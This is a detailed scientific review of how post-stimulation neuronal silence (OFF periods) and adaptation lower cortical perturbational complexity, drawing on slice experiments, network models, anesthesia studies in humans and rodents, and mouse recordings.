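Norepinephrine and carbachol change many processes at once, so their effect on the score can't be attributed to a single potassium current. Carbachol, for example, weakens excitatory transmission between neurons. Experiments on individual currents suggest that none of them accounts for the whole change. Dalla Porta, Barbero-Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *M-current modulation of cortical slow oscillations*, blocked the M-current, a potassium current that acetylcholine suppresses, in ten ferret slices. Up states lengthened almost fourfold, from 0.50 to 1.89 seconds, but down states still occurred and lasted about as long as before. In their model, longer periods of persistent firing replaced the regular alternation only when they also made the neurons more excitable in another way. *H-current modulation of cortical Up and Down states* reports similarly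 prolonged up states after a reduction in the h-current, a hyperpolarization-activated current that neuromodulators also affect. These experiments examined spontaneous activity, so they don't show how either current affects the response to a pulse.

The arrangement of the connections matters too. For *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (2021), Colombi, Nieus and colleagues separated cortical neurons from rat embryos and let them grow new connections on a plate of electrodes. These networks fire in slow, synchronized bursts but lack the layers and organized circuits of real cortex. In nine cultures, carbachol broke up the bursts and more than doubled the complexity of spontaneous activity. PCI rose by only 22%, or by a nonsignificant 11% when one unusual culture was excluded. The responses became smaller but kept much the same shape. Colombi and colleagues infer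 that activating a network with neuromodulators can't produce a complex response unless the network has a suitable structure. The comparison with slices is imperfect, though, because the culture experiments used no norepinephrine and 40 times as much carbachol as the slice experiments.

Slices keep the local structure of the cortex but lack the thalamus and connections to distant areas. Slices also spend far more time silent than the sleeping human cortex, which is active for most of the night. Ferrets are probably not a special case, since *Spatiotemporal network dynamics and structural correlates in the human cerebral cortex* (2025) reports spontaneous up and down states in slices from patients with epilepsy.

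Pigorini and colleagues suggested that signals returning from other areas help keep the waking response phase-locked. Slices receive no such signals, yet a few millimeters of cortex treated with norepinephrine and carbachol stayed phase-locked for most of a second or longer. Local circuits can therefore sustain a response by themselves once the silence is short enough. Testing whether a silence in one area also prevents distant areas from responding in complex ways requires an intact brain or a model of one.

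## A network model of activity, fatigue and silence

The drugs that shortened the silence in slices of cortex also changed firing rates, synapses and several currents. In a simulation, researchers can change how strongly firing tires the neurons without changing anything else. Cattani, Galluzzi and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity*, did this with a small patch of simulated cortex, and then with two connected patches. The team included Massimini and Pigorini, whose human recordings the model was meant to explain.

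### The neurons and their fatigue

The patch, or module, has 6,300 excitatory and 2,580 inhibitory neurons with random connections. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, a standard simplification that reduces a cell to a single voltage. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and between spikes it leaks back toward rest. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches 20 millivolts above rest, and the voltage then drops to 15. Each excitatory neuron also receives random spikes from about 3,300 outside sources, which represent the rest of the brain. The number of these sources sets the module's level of excitation.

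Two equations describe an excitatory neuron:

dV/dt = −V/τ + input − gₐ · a

da/dt = −a/τₐ + 1 for each spike

V is the voltage, and −V/τ is the leak, with τ = 20 milliseconds. The neuron's fatigue, a, rises by 1 with every spike and decays with a time constant τₐ of 150 milliseconds, so about 14% of it remains after 300 milliseconds. The adaptation strength, gₐ, sets how much a given amount of fatigue lowers the voltage. The last term of the first equation represents the potassium currents that follow firing. The inhibitory neurons have no such term.

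A neuron firing steadily at 20 spikes per second has an average fatigue of 20 × 0.15 = 3. If gₐ is 40 millivolts per second, this fatigue lowers the neuron's average voltage by 40 × 3 × 0.02 = 2.4 millivolts. One extra spike raises the fatigue from 3 to 4.

An active network has already built up some fatigue when a magnetic pulse arrives, so a few extra spikes may be enough to end its activity. This could help resolve the earlier problem that slow potassium currents seem to have too little time to build up after the pulse.

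### From spikes to firing rates

Nearly 9,000 voltages are hard to reason about, so Cattani and colleagues also used a mean-field approximation. It treats the module as an infinitely large population and tracks only three averages: the excitatory firing rate E, the inhibitory firing rate I and the fatigue a.

τ₁ · dE/dt = −E + Φ₁(μ₁, σ₁)

τ₂ · dI/dt = −I + Φ₂(μ₂, σ₂)

da/dt = −a/τₐ + E

The function Φ gives the rate at which neurons would fire if their input stayed as it is now. It depends on the average input, μ, and the size of its fluctuations, σ, because fluctuations can make a neuron fire even when the average input is too weak. In the first two equations, each rate moves toward its value of Φ, within about 20 milliseconds for excitatory neurons and 10 for inhibitory ones. The third is the earlier fatigue equation with the firing rate in place of individual spikes.

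Fatigue affects the network by lowering the average input to the excitatory neurons. With the paper's connection numbers, that input in millivolts per second is:

μ₁ = 72E − 142I + X − gₐ · a

Here 72E is the excitation the neurons get from one another, 142I is the inhibition, and X is the input from outside. When firing is steady, a equals 0.15E, so fatigue subtracts 0.15 · gₐ · E. That cancels about 6% of the recurrent excitation at the adaptation strength Cattani and colleagues use for wakefulness, and about 9% at the strength they use for deep sleep. This small difference can probably matter because inhibition already offsets much of the excitation, leaving the network close to the point where it can no longer keep itself firing.

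The approximation predicts the shape of the boundaries between kinds of activity better than their position. To match the simulated neurons, Cattani and colleagues had to shift the theory's predictions by 310 outside sources, about twice the width of the range they explored. They attribute the mismatch to the theory's assumptions of infinitely many neurons and very small synaptic inputs. Most of the results below come from the simulated neurons, so they don't depend on this correction.

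### How a pulse tips the network into silence

The network's state is a point on a graph with fatigue on the horizontal axis and the excitatory firing rate on the vertical axis. Two curves guide the point as it moves.

The first is the straight line a = 0.15E, along which fatigue is constant. Above the line, the neurons fire fast enough for fatigue to build up, and below it fatigue decays. The second curve, along which the firing rate is constant, is roughly S-shaped. Firing sustains itself on the upper branch, and the network is nearly silent on the lower one. The middle branch is unstable, so the rate climbs to the upper branch if it starts above the middle one and falls to the lower branch if it starts below. The upper branch ends at the level of fatigue beyond which recurrent excitation can't keep the neurons firing.

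In the simulation, a pulse quadruples the outside input to the excitatory neurons for 2 milliseconds. If it silences the network, the point moves like this:

1. Before the pulse, the point rests where the straight line crosses the upper branch. The neurons gain fatigue as fast as they lose it.
2. The pulse drives the firing rate up. Fatigue has hardly changed yet, so the point moves almost straight up.
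3. The burst of spikes adds fatigue, and the point moves to the right. Meanwhile the rate falls back, partly because the burst has also excited the inhibitory neurons.
4. If the point passes the end of the upper branch, or dips below the middle one, firing collapses. This is the start of the OFF period.
5. With the neurons silent, fatigue decays and the point drifts left along the lower branch, until firing can start again.

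Adaptation strength, gₐ, determines how close the resting point is to the edge. When gₐ is low, the same burst moves the point in a short loop back to where it started.

The effect of a pulse also depends on when it arrives. Destexhe and colleagues describe simulations in which the same pulse ends an up state if the network is active and fatigued, but starts one if it arrives late in a down state, when the fatigue has worn off.

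### From wakefulness to burst suppression

Cattani and colleagues kept the outside input fixed and raised the adaptation strength in steps. At each step they ran 50 two-second trials with a pulse and 50 without, and counted how many contained an OFF period, which they defined as a drop in the firing rate below 5 spikes per second.

| Adaptation strength (mV/s) | Spontaneous activity | Trials with an OFF period, no pulse | Trials with an OFF period, after a pulse | Resembles |
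|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Steady firing | 0% | 0% | Wakefulness |
| 40 | Steady firing with very rare OFF periods | 6% | 76% | Stage 2 sleep |
| 45 | Firing with frequent OFF periods | 76% | 100% | Stage N3 sleep |
| 57.5 | Regular alternation of firing and silence | 100% | 100% | General anesthesia |
| 90 | Long silences | 100% | 100% | Burst suppression |

Burst suppression is an EEG pattern of very deep anesthesia and some comas, in which long flat stretches alternate with bursts of activity.

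The contrast between 30 and 45 comes partly from the choice of pulse. Cattani and colleagues tried several pulse strengths and chose one that never silenced the wake-like network and always silenced the one resembling deep sleep. These two rows therefore show only that such a pulse exists, which is weaker than a prediction. The 76% at 40 would also change with a different pulse. A strong enough pulse might silence even a wake-like network, which would fit the finding that electrical pulses sometimes suppress activity in awake people.

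Lowering excitation has a similar effect to raising adaptation, because the neurons have less input to keep them active. Cattani and colleagues conclude from the slope of the boundary on their diagram that adaptation has the stronger influence. They think the slice experiments support this, because norepinephrine and carbachol restored a wake-like response better than kainate did.

The slope of a line on a diagram depends on the scales of its axes, though, and on this diagram adaptation varies fivefold while the number of outside sources varies by less than 5%. Adaptation had to rise by 50%, from 30 to 45, to take the network from wake-like to sleep-like activity. With adaptation held at 42.5, removing about 3% of the outside sources produced similar changes. In percentage terms, the network is far more sensitive to excitation than to adaptation. Which matters more in a real brain depends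 on how much each changes between wakefulness and sleep, and we can't learn that from the model.

### What a pulse can reveal

The most interesting result in the table is at an adaptation strength of 40, where three quarters of pulses silence the network even though it enters an OFF period only about once every 16 seconds when left alone. Most of the time, its activity looks like that of the wake-like network.

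The graph of fatigue against firing rate explains the difference. The active state is stable at this setting, so the network returns to it after small disturbances, but it is close to the threshold beyond which it falls silent. Ordinary fluctuations seldom push the network past that threshold, whereas a pulse usually does. A pulse can therefore show how close the network is to falling silent even when a passive recording contains few silent periods.

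Physiologists had already found that pulses evoked OFF periods in sleeping people whose EEG was calm just beforehand. Cattani and colleagues match the same model setting to recordings from some awake patients with brain injuries. The model offers a reason for this pattern and suggests that it should occur only in a fairly narrow range of conditions, since a pronounced gap between evoked and spontaneous OFF periods appeared in about 10% of the combinations of adaptation and excitation that the team explored.

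If OFF periods come at random, once every 16 seconds on average, a passive observer would need to watch for about 48 seconds to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Two pulses would give a chance of about 94%. Watching for a minute would therefore do nearly as well, provided that the observer could recognize a single OFF period. That is difficult in scalp recordings, where a brief silence in one small area is easy to miss. An evoked silence comes at a known time, so researchers can align many trials and compare them.

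The gap was larger when excitation was very high, with about 84% of pulses evoking an OFF period and no OFF periods occurring in the trials without a pulse. But those trials add up to only 100 seconds, so OFF periods might have appeared in a longer recording.

The figure of 16 seconds also depends on the size of the simulated network. Cattani and colleagues attribute the rare spontaneous OFF periods to random fluctuations, which are larger in smaller populations. A module with more neurons should fall silent by itself even less often, while a pulse that reaches all its excitatory cells should work about as well. Real cortex may not follow this rule, because its neurons share inputs that can fluctuate together.

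### Two connected modules

To test whether a silence interrupts communication, Cattani and colleagues joined two identical modules through sparse excitatory connections in both directions. Signals took about 55 milliseconds to travel one way and 50 to return. They sent a pulse to the first module in 250 trials and measured the response of the second.

With low adaptation (48 millivolts per second), the two modules exchanged activity repeatedly. The second module responded with a series of waves whose timing was consistent across trials. A round trip takes about 105 milliseconds if only the delays are counted, so the exchange should have a rhythm of roughly 10 Hz.

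With high adaptation (78 millivolts per second), the second module produced only a few waves and then fell silent. When it became active again, its power recovered over a broad range of frequencies, but phase-locking between 5 and 30 Hz did not return. Weak phase-locking is easier to detect in 250 trials than in the 30 that Pigorini and colleagues had from each patient, so its absence in the model is more convincing.

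The connections between the modules were equally strong in both conditions. Adaptation alone can therefore end an exchange between two areas whose wiring and synapses are intact, as the explanation of the human results requires.

Cattani and colleagues name two sources of randomness in the restart. One is the network's level of fatigue when the pulse arrives. If fatigue is 25% higher at the start of the silence on one trial than on another, it takes about 33 milliseconds longer to decay to the same level. That is a third of a cycle at 10 Hz, and variation of this size between trials would remove most of the phase-locking at that frequency.

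The other source is chance activity during the silence, which affects when firing restarts. In *Detailed study of bifurcations in a rate model*, Windisch and Simon (2026) studied a related model with no random input. They found that complete silence is stable wherever it is possible, so a completely silent network would never restart without noise.

To limit computation, Cattani and colleagues ran the two-module simulation only at two extremes, a wake-like condition and one like N3 sleep or deep anesthesia. They did not test an intermediate condition, in which OFF periods are rare until a pulse evokes one. This gap is important because they match that condition to stage 2 sleep and to brain-injured patients, and they have not shown that an evoked silence also ends phase-locking there. At high adaptation, the modules often fall silent without a pulse, and these silences could also contribute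 to the loss of phase-locking.

### Two meanings of "bistable"

The physiological and mathematical senses of "bistable" apply to different parts of Cattani and colleagues' diagram. In one region, the network is bistable in the mathematical sense, because adaptation is too weak to force it out of either firing or near-silence. Cattani and colleagues call this the classical meaning and say the region is not the focus of their work. None of the five settings in the table falls inside it.

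What physiologists call cortical bistability covers the settings from 40 to 57.5. At 40, the network has one stable condition, steady firing, and the silence that follows a pulse is a temporary excursion from it. At 57.5, neither firing nor silence lasts, and the network cycles between them. (Close to the boundary, steady firing and the slow cycle can both be stable, but even there the network can't rest in silence.)

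The two meanings are easy to confuse because they nearly coincide over a short enough time. The network can have two stable states as long as fatigue stays fixed, as in Compte and colleagues' simulation. Windisch and Simon describe two useful terms from an earlier model. A metastable state is stable even when fatigue can change, so only noise can end it, while a quasi-stable state lasts only until a change in fatigue ends it.

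Levenstein, Buzsáki and Rinzel (2019), in *NREM sleep in the rodent neocortex and hippocampus reflects excitable dynamics*, tried to infer which kind of network the sleeping cortex is from the lengths of its up and down states. They used a simpler model with one population of neurons and the same two ingredients, recurrent excitation and fatigue. In this model, a stable state lasts for long and very variable times because only a large enough chance fluctuation can end it. A temporary state is shorter and more regular because fatigue sets its length.

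In naturally sleeping rats, up states lasted 1.7 seconds on average and down states 0.21 seconds. The standard deviation of up-state durations was 1.1 times their mean, compared with 0.38 times for down states. Levenstein and colleagues concluded that the rat cortex in NREM sleep is "excitable", with a stable active state that brief silences interrupt. They state that it is not bistable in the mathematical sense, although many physiologists would call the same recordings bistable.

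This conclusion supports Cattani and colleagues' picture of sleep, since their networks at 40 and 45 also fire most of the time and occasionally fall silent. But in the rat model a momentary drop in input starts the silence, whereas a magnetic pulse excites the neurons, so it has to cause silence indirectly, through the fatigue and inhibition that follow.

Other preparations seem to behave differently. Levenstein and colleagues cite work in which fatigue drove a true oscillation between up and down states in slices. In *UP-DOWN cortical dynamics reflect state transitions in a bistable network*, Jercog, Roxin and colleagues (2017) studied anesthetized rats. Both up and down states varied widely in length, and firing did not decline significantly during an up state, as would be expected if fatigue were strong. They explained the recordings with a network model that is bistable in the mathematical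 sense, in which random fluctuations cause the switches between states. This explanation is an inference from a model that fits the data. Demonstrating bistability directly would require pushing the cortex from one state to the other and showing that it stays there.

The explanation of low complexity requires neurons to fall silent after a strong activation and restart at an unpredictable time. A network with only one stable state can do this, so the explanation doesn't depend on two stable states, although they may exist in some anesthetized animals.

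### What the model leaves out

The simulated module has no layers or realistic arrangement of connections, and the model has no thalamus to help start or stop the firing. A pulse reaches every excitatory neuron in the stimulated module equally, and the model doesn't distinguish magnetic from electrical stimulation. The output is a local firing rate, which can't be compared directly with scalp voltage. Cattani and colleagues therefore looked only for a qualitative match with the human data.

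The model also provides little evidence about what causes the fatigue. Cattani and colleagues chose a potassium current but argue that weakening synapses or slow inhibition would give similar curves. If so, the explanation doesn't depend on which mechanism dominates, but the model's success is also no evidence that potassium currents are responsible in a real cortex. The model shows that fatigue is sufficient to produce the silence and the random restart, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

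Two modules are also too few to give a meaningful complexity score, so testing the last step of the proposed chain requires a larger model. In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) connected 68 simulated regions according to a map of human white matter and gave the excitatory neurons a similar adaptation term. The perturbational complexity index stayed high at moderate adaptation, then dropped sharply as adaptation increased further and the network began to produce slow waves.

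The score can also fall without strong adaptation. In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) made inhibition last longer or excitation fade faster, as anesthetics do, and got even lower scores with a quarter of the adaptation they used for sleep. They used faster-fading excitation to represent both xenon and ketamine. The low score fits xenon, but people under ketamine still have high scores, so the simulation misses something that affects complexity.

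## Silent periods under anesthesia and in sleeping rodents

Anesthetics can provide a test of the explanation that sleep alone can't, because different drugs make people unresponsive by acting on different receptors and channels. If silence after a pulse keeps complexity low, it should appear under every drug that lowers the complexity score, and be missing or too weak to end the response under any drug that leaves the score high.

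### Four anesthetics in people

In 2010, Ferrarelli and colleagues gave people midazolam, a sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA at GABA-A receptors, and applied magnetic pulses over the premotor cortex. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* reports that the response after loss of consciousness was short and did not spread beyond the stimulated site, much like the response in the 2005 sleep experiment. Casali and colleagues later reported average PCI scores of 0.28 under midazolam and 0.23 under both propofol and xenon, compared with 0.55 in wakefulness.

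Propofol acts largely on the same receptors as midazolam, while xenon increases the flow of potassium through "two-pore" channels, which are open even when a neuron is at rest. Yet both drugs lead to the same low average. This is less surprising given Cattani and colleagues' model, in which reducing the network's excitation brought it closer to silence, much as stronger adaptation did.

Responses can differ even when their average is the same. Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, applied pulses to the frontal and parietal cortex under each drug. Under propofol, a pulse evoked a small slow wave that stayed local, while under xenon it evoked a large one that took the same form over the whole cortex. These resemble the two responses found in sleep. Under ketamine, the response was complex and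 resembled that of wakefulness.

All the participants had been unresponsive, but their accounts afterwards differed. As Sarasso and colleagues report, nobody described an experience after propofol or xenon, while people who had received ketamine told of long, vivid dreams unrelated to their surroundings. The score therefore followed the reports and not the behavior. (Anesthetics can also impair memory, so a missing report is weaker evidence about experience than a vivid one.)

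In these experiments, the slow waves under propofol and xenon are indirect evidence of OFF periods, and the comparison shows only that slow waves and low complexity scores occur together.

### Single neurons under propofol

Lewis, Weiner and colleagues (2012), in *Rapid fragmentation of neuronal networks at the onset of propofol-induced unconsciousness*, recorded single neurons while people lost consciousness. According to Massachusetts General Hospital, there were three patients, all of whom already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. A slow oscillation (below 1 Hz) began abruptly, and the patients lost consciousness within seconds.

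From then on, neurons fired only during a limited part of each slow cycle and were silent for the rest. Their firing rates fluctuated and could return to the level before the drug. Neurons less than 4 millimeters apart kept the same fine timing relationships as in wakefulness. So local circuits still worked when they were active, but propofol had limited their activity to short periods.

Areas farther apart went through the cycle at different times, which breaks up communication in space as well. If two areas can each fire for half of every cycle, they are active together half the time when they are in step, but only a quarter of the time when their timing is unrelated. In the second case, a signal from one area will often reach the other while it is silent.

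In the patients, slow waves were synchronous over millimeters but out of step between areas centimeters apart. *Sevoflurane Induces Coherent Slow-Delta Oscillations in Rats* reports that slow waves in distant regions were highly coherent under another anesthetic. This seems to contradict the human result, but distant regions in a rat are only millimeters apart, so the two findings are consistent.

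In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021) found similar silences in macaques. Spiking in the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex became tied to up states, which alternated about once a second with down states of little or no spiking.

Spike recordings therefore showed silent periods under propofol in both species. These periods were spontaneous, and neither experiment measured perturbational complexity, so the results don't show what happens after a pulse. They do fit Pigorini and colleagues' suggestion that spontaneous down states may be enough to fragment the network under anesthesia, even if they aren't enough in sleep.

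### The first measurement in living rats

In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021), Arena, Comolatti and colleagues were the first to apply PCI directly to living nonhuman animals. They placed 16 screw electrodes through the skulls of rats, touching the membrane over the brain, and a pair of stimulating wires in the right secondary motor cortex, which has widespread connections and resembles the human premotor cortex. The wires mostly ended in layers 2 and 3, whose cells project to other cortical areas.

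After several days of habituation to having their heads and bodies held still, the awake rats received a 1-millisecond pulse of 50 microamperes every 10 seconds. They then received the same pulses under propofol, sevoflurane or ketamine. Most rats received all three drugs, on different days and in random order. The experimenters raised each dose only until the rat stopped reacting to a tail pinch, so the rats were about equally unresponsive under each drug. They also filmed the whiskers of four awake rats, because this part of the cortex can move them. Trains of pulses moved the whiskers, but single pulses caused no detectable movement, so sensations from moving whiskers are unlikely to explain the long waking response.

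The researchers calculated PCIst from 80 to 600 milliseconds after the pulse. They also measured high-frequency power at 20–40 Hz and phase-locking at 8–40 Hz.

| Drug | Rats | PCIst, awake | PCIst, under the drug | Power at 20–40 Hz under the drug, relative to baseline | End of phase-locking, awake | End of phase-locking, under the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 9 | 42.4 | 6.6 | −0.8 dB | 320 ms | 130 ms |
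| Sevoflurane | 10 | 32.5 | 8.6 | −1.0 dB | 270 ms | 120 ms |
| Ketamine | 8 | 41.8 | 21.1 | −1.5 dB | 320 ms | 230 ms |

In wakefulness, the same measure of power was about 4 decibels above baseline, or two and a half times the level before the pulse. Propofol and sevoflurane turned this rise into a drop, and phase-locking ended soon after the drop began. Under propofol, some fast activity came back later in about a third of the channels, but its timing was no longer consistent. The depth electrodes had recorded the same sequence in sleeping people.

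The two drugs simplified the response in space and time. Under propofol, the number of independent time courses in the response fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the average number of transitions in each fell from 9.4 to 4.1. Coordination between areas also fell. Between 180 and 300 milliseconds after the pulse, the average channel had a newly consistent phase relationship with 62% of the others in wakefulness and 16% under propofol.

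The timing in the rats fits the hypothesis better than the timing in people. In people, complexity began to grow differently in sleep and wakefulness before high-frequency suppression was detectable. In the rats, the complexity scores were similar just after the pulse and differed significantly from about 80 milliseconds onward, which is also when suppression began on average. This match is approximate because the researchers calculated the score in 100-millisecond windows.

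Under propofol, power fell by an average of only 0.8 decibels, or about 17% from baseline, although Arena and colleagues call the suppression "profound". The average is small partly because the researchers set changes that weren't statistically significant to zero and averaged over a window that ran to 180 milliseconds, although the suppression had usually ended by about 130. The baseline also contained spontaneous slow waves, so it probably already included some silence, which would make the drop smaller. Still, a drop of this size can't show by itself that most neurons stopped firing, and the researchers say their evidence for down states is indirect.

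### What stronger pulses showed

To test whether propofol lowered complexity by weakening the pulse's initial effect, the researchers varied the current from 40 to 100 microamperes in five rats. The first deflection grew with the current and was about equally large in wakefulness and under propofol. Complexity was still lower under propofol in every rat at every current, so a weak initial response can't explain the result.

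Stronger pulses also led to deeper and longer suppression under propofol, but not in wakefulness. This difference is expected if the suppression comes from adaptation, and is harder to explain if the drug merely damps all activity.

Under propofol, phase-locking ended later when the suppression ended later (R² = 0.33). The end of phase-locking correlated more weakly with the moment of deepest suppression (R² = 0.21) and not at all with the onset of suppression. If the variable restart of firing destroys the timing, rather than the start of the silence, phase-locking should last until about the end of the silence. On average, both ended at around 130 milliseconds. The correlation comes from 20 points in five rats, and points from the same rat aren't independent, so I would treat it as suggestive.

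If longer silences lower complexity, stronger pulses should also have lowered the score. But after the first 80 milliseconds, the score under propofol did not change significantly with pulse strength, probably because it was already too low to fall much further. The experiment therefore shows that the pulse controls the depth of the suppression, but it doesn't establish that this suppression determines the score. The slice experiments are still better evidence for that, because the score rose when drugs shortened the silence.

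### The ketamine exception

Ketamine gave the deepest average suppression of the three drugs, and the suppression began at about the same time as under propofol. Its complexity score was about three times the propofol score, though still half of the waking one. Under the simple version of the hypothesis, it should have been at least as low as the propofol score.

After the suppression, however, fast activity returned in 90% of channels, compared with 33% under propofol, and in some rats it still had consistent timing. Phase-locking lasted long in nearly half the animals, and its average duration did not differ significantly from that in wakefulness. The number of independent time courses was also close to its waking value, so the areas still responded differently from one another. The score was lower mainly because each time course had fewer transitions.

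High-frequency suppression is therefore not enough to produce a very low complexity score. Arena and colleagues suggest that the suppression under ketamine may not be a true down state. Ketamine raises spontaneous activity, so high-frequency power can fall below this raised baseline while many neurons keep firing, or while they receive less input without being hyperpolarized. Only intracellular recordings could settle this. The earlier human study doesn't help, because it included no test for signs of bistability under ketamine.

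The intermediate score also differs from the human result, where complexity under ketamine stayed close to its waking level. Dose may partly explain this. *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia is selectively associated with activity* reports that rats on a low dose were unresponsive but still had high scores, and that the score changed at a higher dose. Arena and colleagues chose a dose that abolished reactions to pain, which may have been high enough to reduce complexity.

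### Natural sleep and the deep layers

In 2023, Cavelli and colleagues measured PCIst in freely moving rats and mice, both awake and asleep. Arena and colleagues had not studied sleep, and their rats couldn't move. PCIst was lower in NREM sleep and under anesthesia with slow waves than in wakefulness or REM sleep. People show the same pattern, and the high scores in REM sleep again show that sleep itself does not explain the low scores.

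Low perturbational complexity scores coincided with an OFF period, which Cavelli and colleagues describe as neuronal silence. They conclude that their results support the idea that silence lowers the score by disrupting causal interactions. But this part of the evidence is correlational, because the animals moved between states naturally and everything else that differs between NREM sleep and wakefulness changed along with the silence.

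Stimulation gave reliable differences between states when it targeted the deep layers of the cortex, but not the superficial layers. Which area the researchers stimulated or recorded from mattered much less, except that recordings from the prefrontal cortex of mice were inconsistent.

This seems to conflict with the Oslo experiment, in which Arena and colleagues found large differences with electrodes mostly in layers 2 and 3. But their data show a related pattern. In six rats, the waking score rose by about 33 points as electrode depth increased from 0.1 to 0.8 millimeters below the surface. The score rose about as steeply under ketamine, but had no significant relationship with depth under propofol or sevoflurane. The contrast between wakefulness and anesthesia therefore grew with depth, because shallow pulses gave lower waking scores, which left less room for a drop. With only six rats,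 each tested at one depth, some of the trend could reflect other differences between the animals.

Physiological evidence suggests that the deep layers matter. In slices, up states often start in these layers, and *A role for the cortex in sleep-wake regulation* implicates layer 5 in generating the slow waves of naturally sleeping mice. A pulse to the deep layers may activate the circuits that either sustain a response or end it with a silent period, while a pulse near the surface may miss those circuits.

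Hönigsperger and colleagues (2024) recorded from all six layers at one site in the somatosensory cortex of mice, together with EEG from the whole cortex. Complexity fell from wakefulness to sevoflurane anesthesia, both across the cortex and within this small region. The local drop agrees with the slice experiments, where a few millimeters of tissue were enough to show the effect.

Spike recordings under sevoflurane showed that firing rates fell and that spikes in the deep layers became less closely tied to the surrounding field. Functional connections between the deep layers and distant areas also weakened, which makes the deep layers a plausible site for the loss of complexity. But neurons could fire less often on average without ever falling silent together after a pulse. The changes accompanied the low complexity score, but they may not have caused it, because sevoflurane alters many things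 at once.

### Degrees of anesthesia

The comparisons so far have mostly been between two conditions, so they don't show whether complexity drops all at once or by degrees. Dasilva and colleagues (2021) gave mice isoflurane at concentrations of 0.1%, 0.34% and 1.16%, and complexity fell with each increase. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* reports that PCIst in other mice fell from 45.5 during wakefulness to 16.5 under isoflurane anesthesia.

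The hypothesis predicts a graded fall in complexity if silences grow longer or more widespread as anesthesia deepens. But complexity would also fall gradually if synapses weakened or neurons became less excitable by degrees, so the dose curve can't separate these explanations. Dasilva and colleagues used a version of the slice index, so their evidence of silence comes from the combined signal of many cells, not from the spikes of individual neurons.

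Arena and colleagues propose a related test that would measure complexity in rats during a long period of wakefulness and the sleep that follows. The longer a rat has been awake, the more readily its cortex should fall silent after a pulse, so complexity should decline during wakefulness and be lowest early in sleep. This would change the tendency to fall silent without any drug, although long wakefulness also affects the brain in other ways.

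### Taking the silences out of the recording

González, Cavelli and colleagues (2023) studied silent periods and complexity without a stimulation pulse in *Sleep disrupts complex spiking dynamics in the neocortex and hippocampus*. They analyzed about 1,600 neurons from 15 rats, recorded in groups of roughly 50 during wakefulness, REM sleep and slow-wave sleep. Down states were directly visible as periods of at least 50 milliseconds in which almost no neuron in the cortical group fired.

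They divided each recording into 50-millisecond steps and counted every neuron's spikes in each step. With 50 neurons, the group's state in one step is a list of 50 counts. If two steps have nearly the same list, the activity has "recurred". Frequent recurrences, especially long runs of them, mean that the activity is repetitive and predictable.

Slow-wave sleep had more recurrences than wakefulness or REM sleep, and these recurrences coincided with down states (the correlation over time was 0.77 in the cortex and 0.84 in the hippocampus). When González and colleagues excluded the down states, the remaining slow-wave sleep activity was about as varied as activity in wakefulness and REM sleep.

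They found the same thing in the local field potential, the voltage around the cells. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity and two other measures of irregularity were lower in slow-wave sleep, and all three recovered once the down states were gone. A synthetic signal built only from the recorded spikes behaved the same way, so muscle activity and signals from distant tissue can't explain the result.

Some of this result follows from the method. Any two silent moments are identical lists of zeros, so they always count as a recurrence, and removing them has to reduce the total. Cutting silences out of a continuous voltage signal also joins pieces that were not adjacent, and the jumps may make the signal look more irregular. The finding that the active periods of sleep were as varied as wakefulness is more informative, because if sleep had simplified the firing patterns themselves, the difference should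 have remained after the silences were removed.

Removing silences from a recording is very different from preventing them in the brain, where their absence would change the activity that follows. González and colleagues partly address this with a simulated network, in which forcing only a fraction of the neurons into down states reproduced the drop in complexity. This shows that silence can lower the complexity of spontaneous activity, but not how far a pulse would have spread or whether its effects would have kept their timing.

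Measures of spontaneous and evoked activity can move in opposite directions. Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024), in *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, compared the PCIst scores of the Oslo rats with measures of the EEG between pulses. Lempel-Ziv complexity distinguished wakefulness well from propofol and sevoflurane anesthesia. But several measures of integrated information, which estimate how much information is lost when a system's parts are treated separately, generally rose under these two drugs while PCIst fell.

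On the spontaneous measures alone, the anesthetized cortex would seem more integrated, but a pulse showed that its areas affected one another less. One explanation Nilsen and colleagues suggest is input from below the cortex, such as from the thalamus. Such input could make activity in cortical areas rise and fall together even if few signals pass between them.

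## Silent periods in the awake brain that do not end the response

In an awake brain, neurons near the stimulated site can also fall silent after a pulse, but the response often continues. This suggests that silence alone isn't enough to make a response simple. The most detailed recordings, which come from mice, suggest that the thalamus helps restart the cortex at a predictable time.

### Burst, silence and rebound in awake mice

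In *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* (2023), Claar, Rembado and colleagues recorded EEG from mice with 30 electrodes placed on the skull, under the scalp. They also inserted up to three Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shanks that each record from 384 sites. The probes recorded spikes from hundreds of neurons in the cortex and thalamus, which let the researchers compare the EEG response with the firing of single cells on the same trials.

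The mice had their heads fixed but could run or rest on a wheel in the dark. A pair of fine wires delivered pulses of 10–100 microamperes to the secondary motor cortex or the primary somatosensory cortex. The wires ended about 0.4 millimeters below the surface, in layers 2 and 3, or about 1.1 millimeters below it, in layers 5 and 6. The researchers chose currents that caused no visible twitches.

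After a deep pulse, cortical neurons near the wires fired a burst within 25 milliseconds and then went quiet for about 125 milliseconds. They then fired again, peaking at about 8 spikes per second, more than twice their rate before the pulse. This rebound occurred in all 16 mice that received deep pulses. Connected parts of the thalamus went through the same sequence but were silent for only about 75 milliseconds. The averaged EEG had two main waves, at about 25 and 180 milliseconds, and the later one coincided with the rebound.

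Superficial pulses also silenced nearby neurons. The paper gives the duration as 94 milliseconds in its results section but 44 milliseconds in its discussion. Only one mouse in six showed a rebound, and the late EEG wave was missing. Only 5% of the recorded thalamic neurons responded, compared with 38% after deep pulses.

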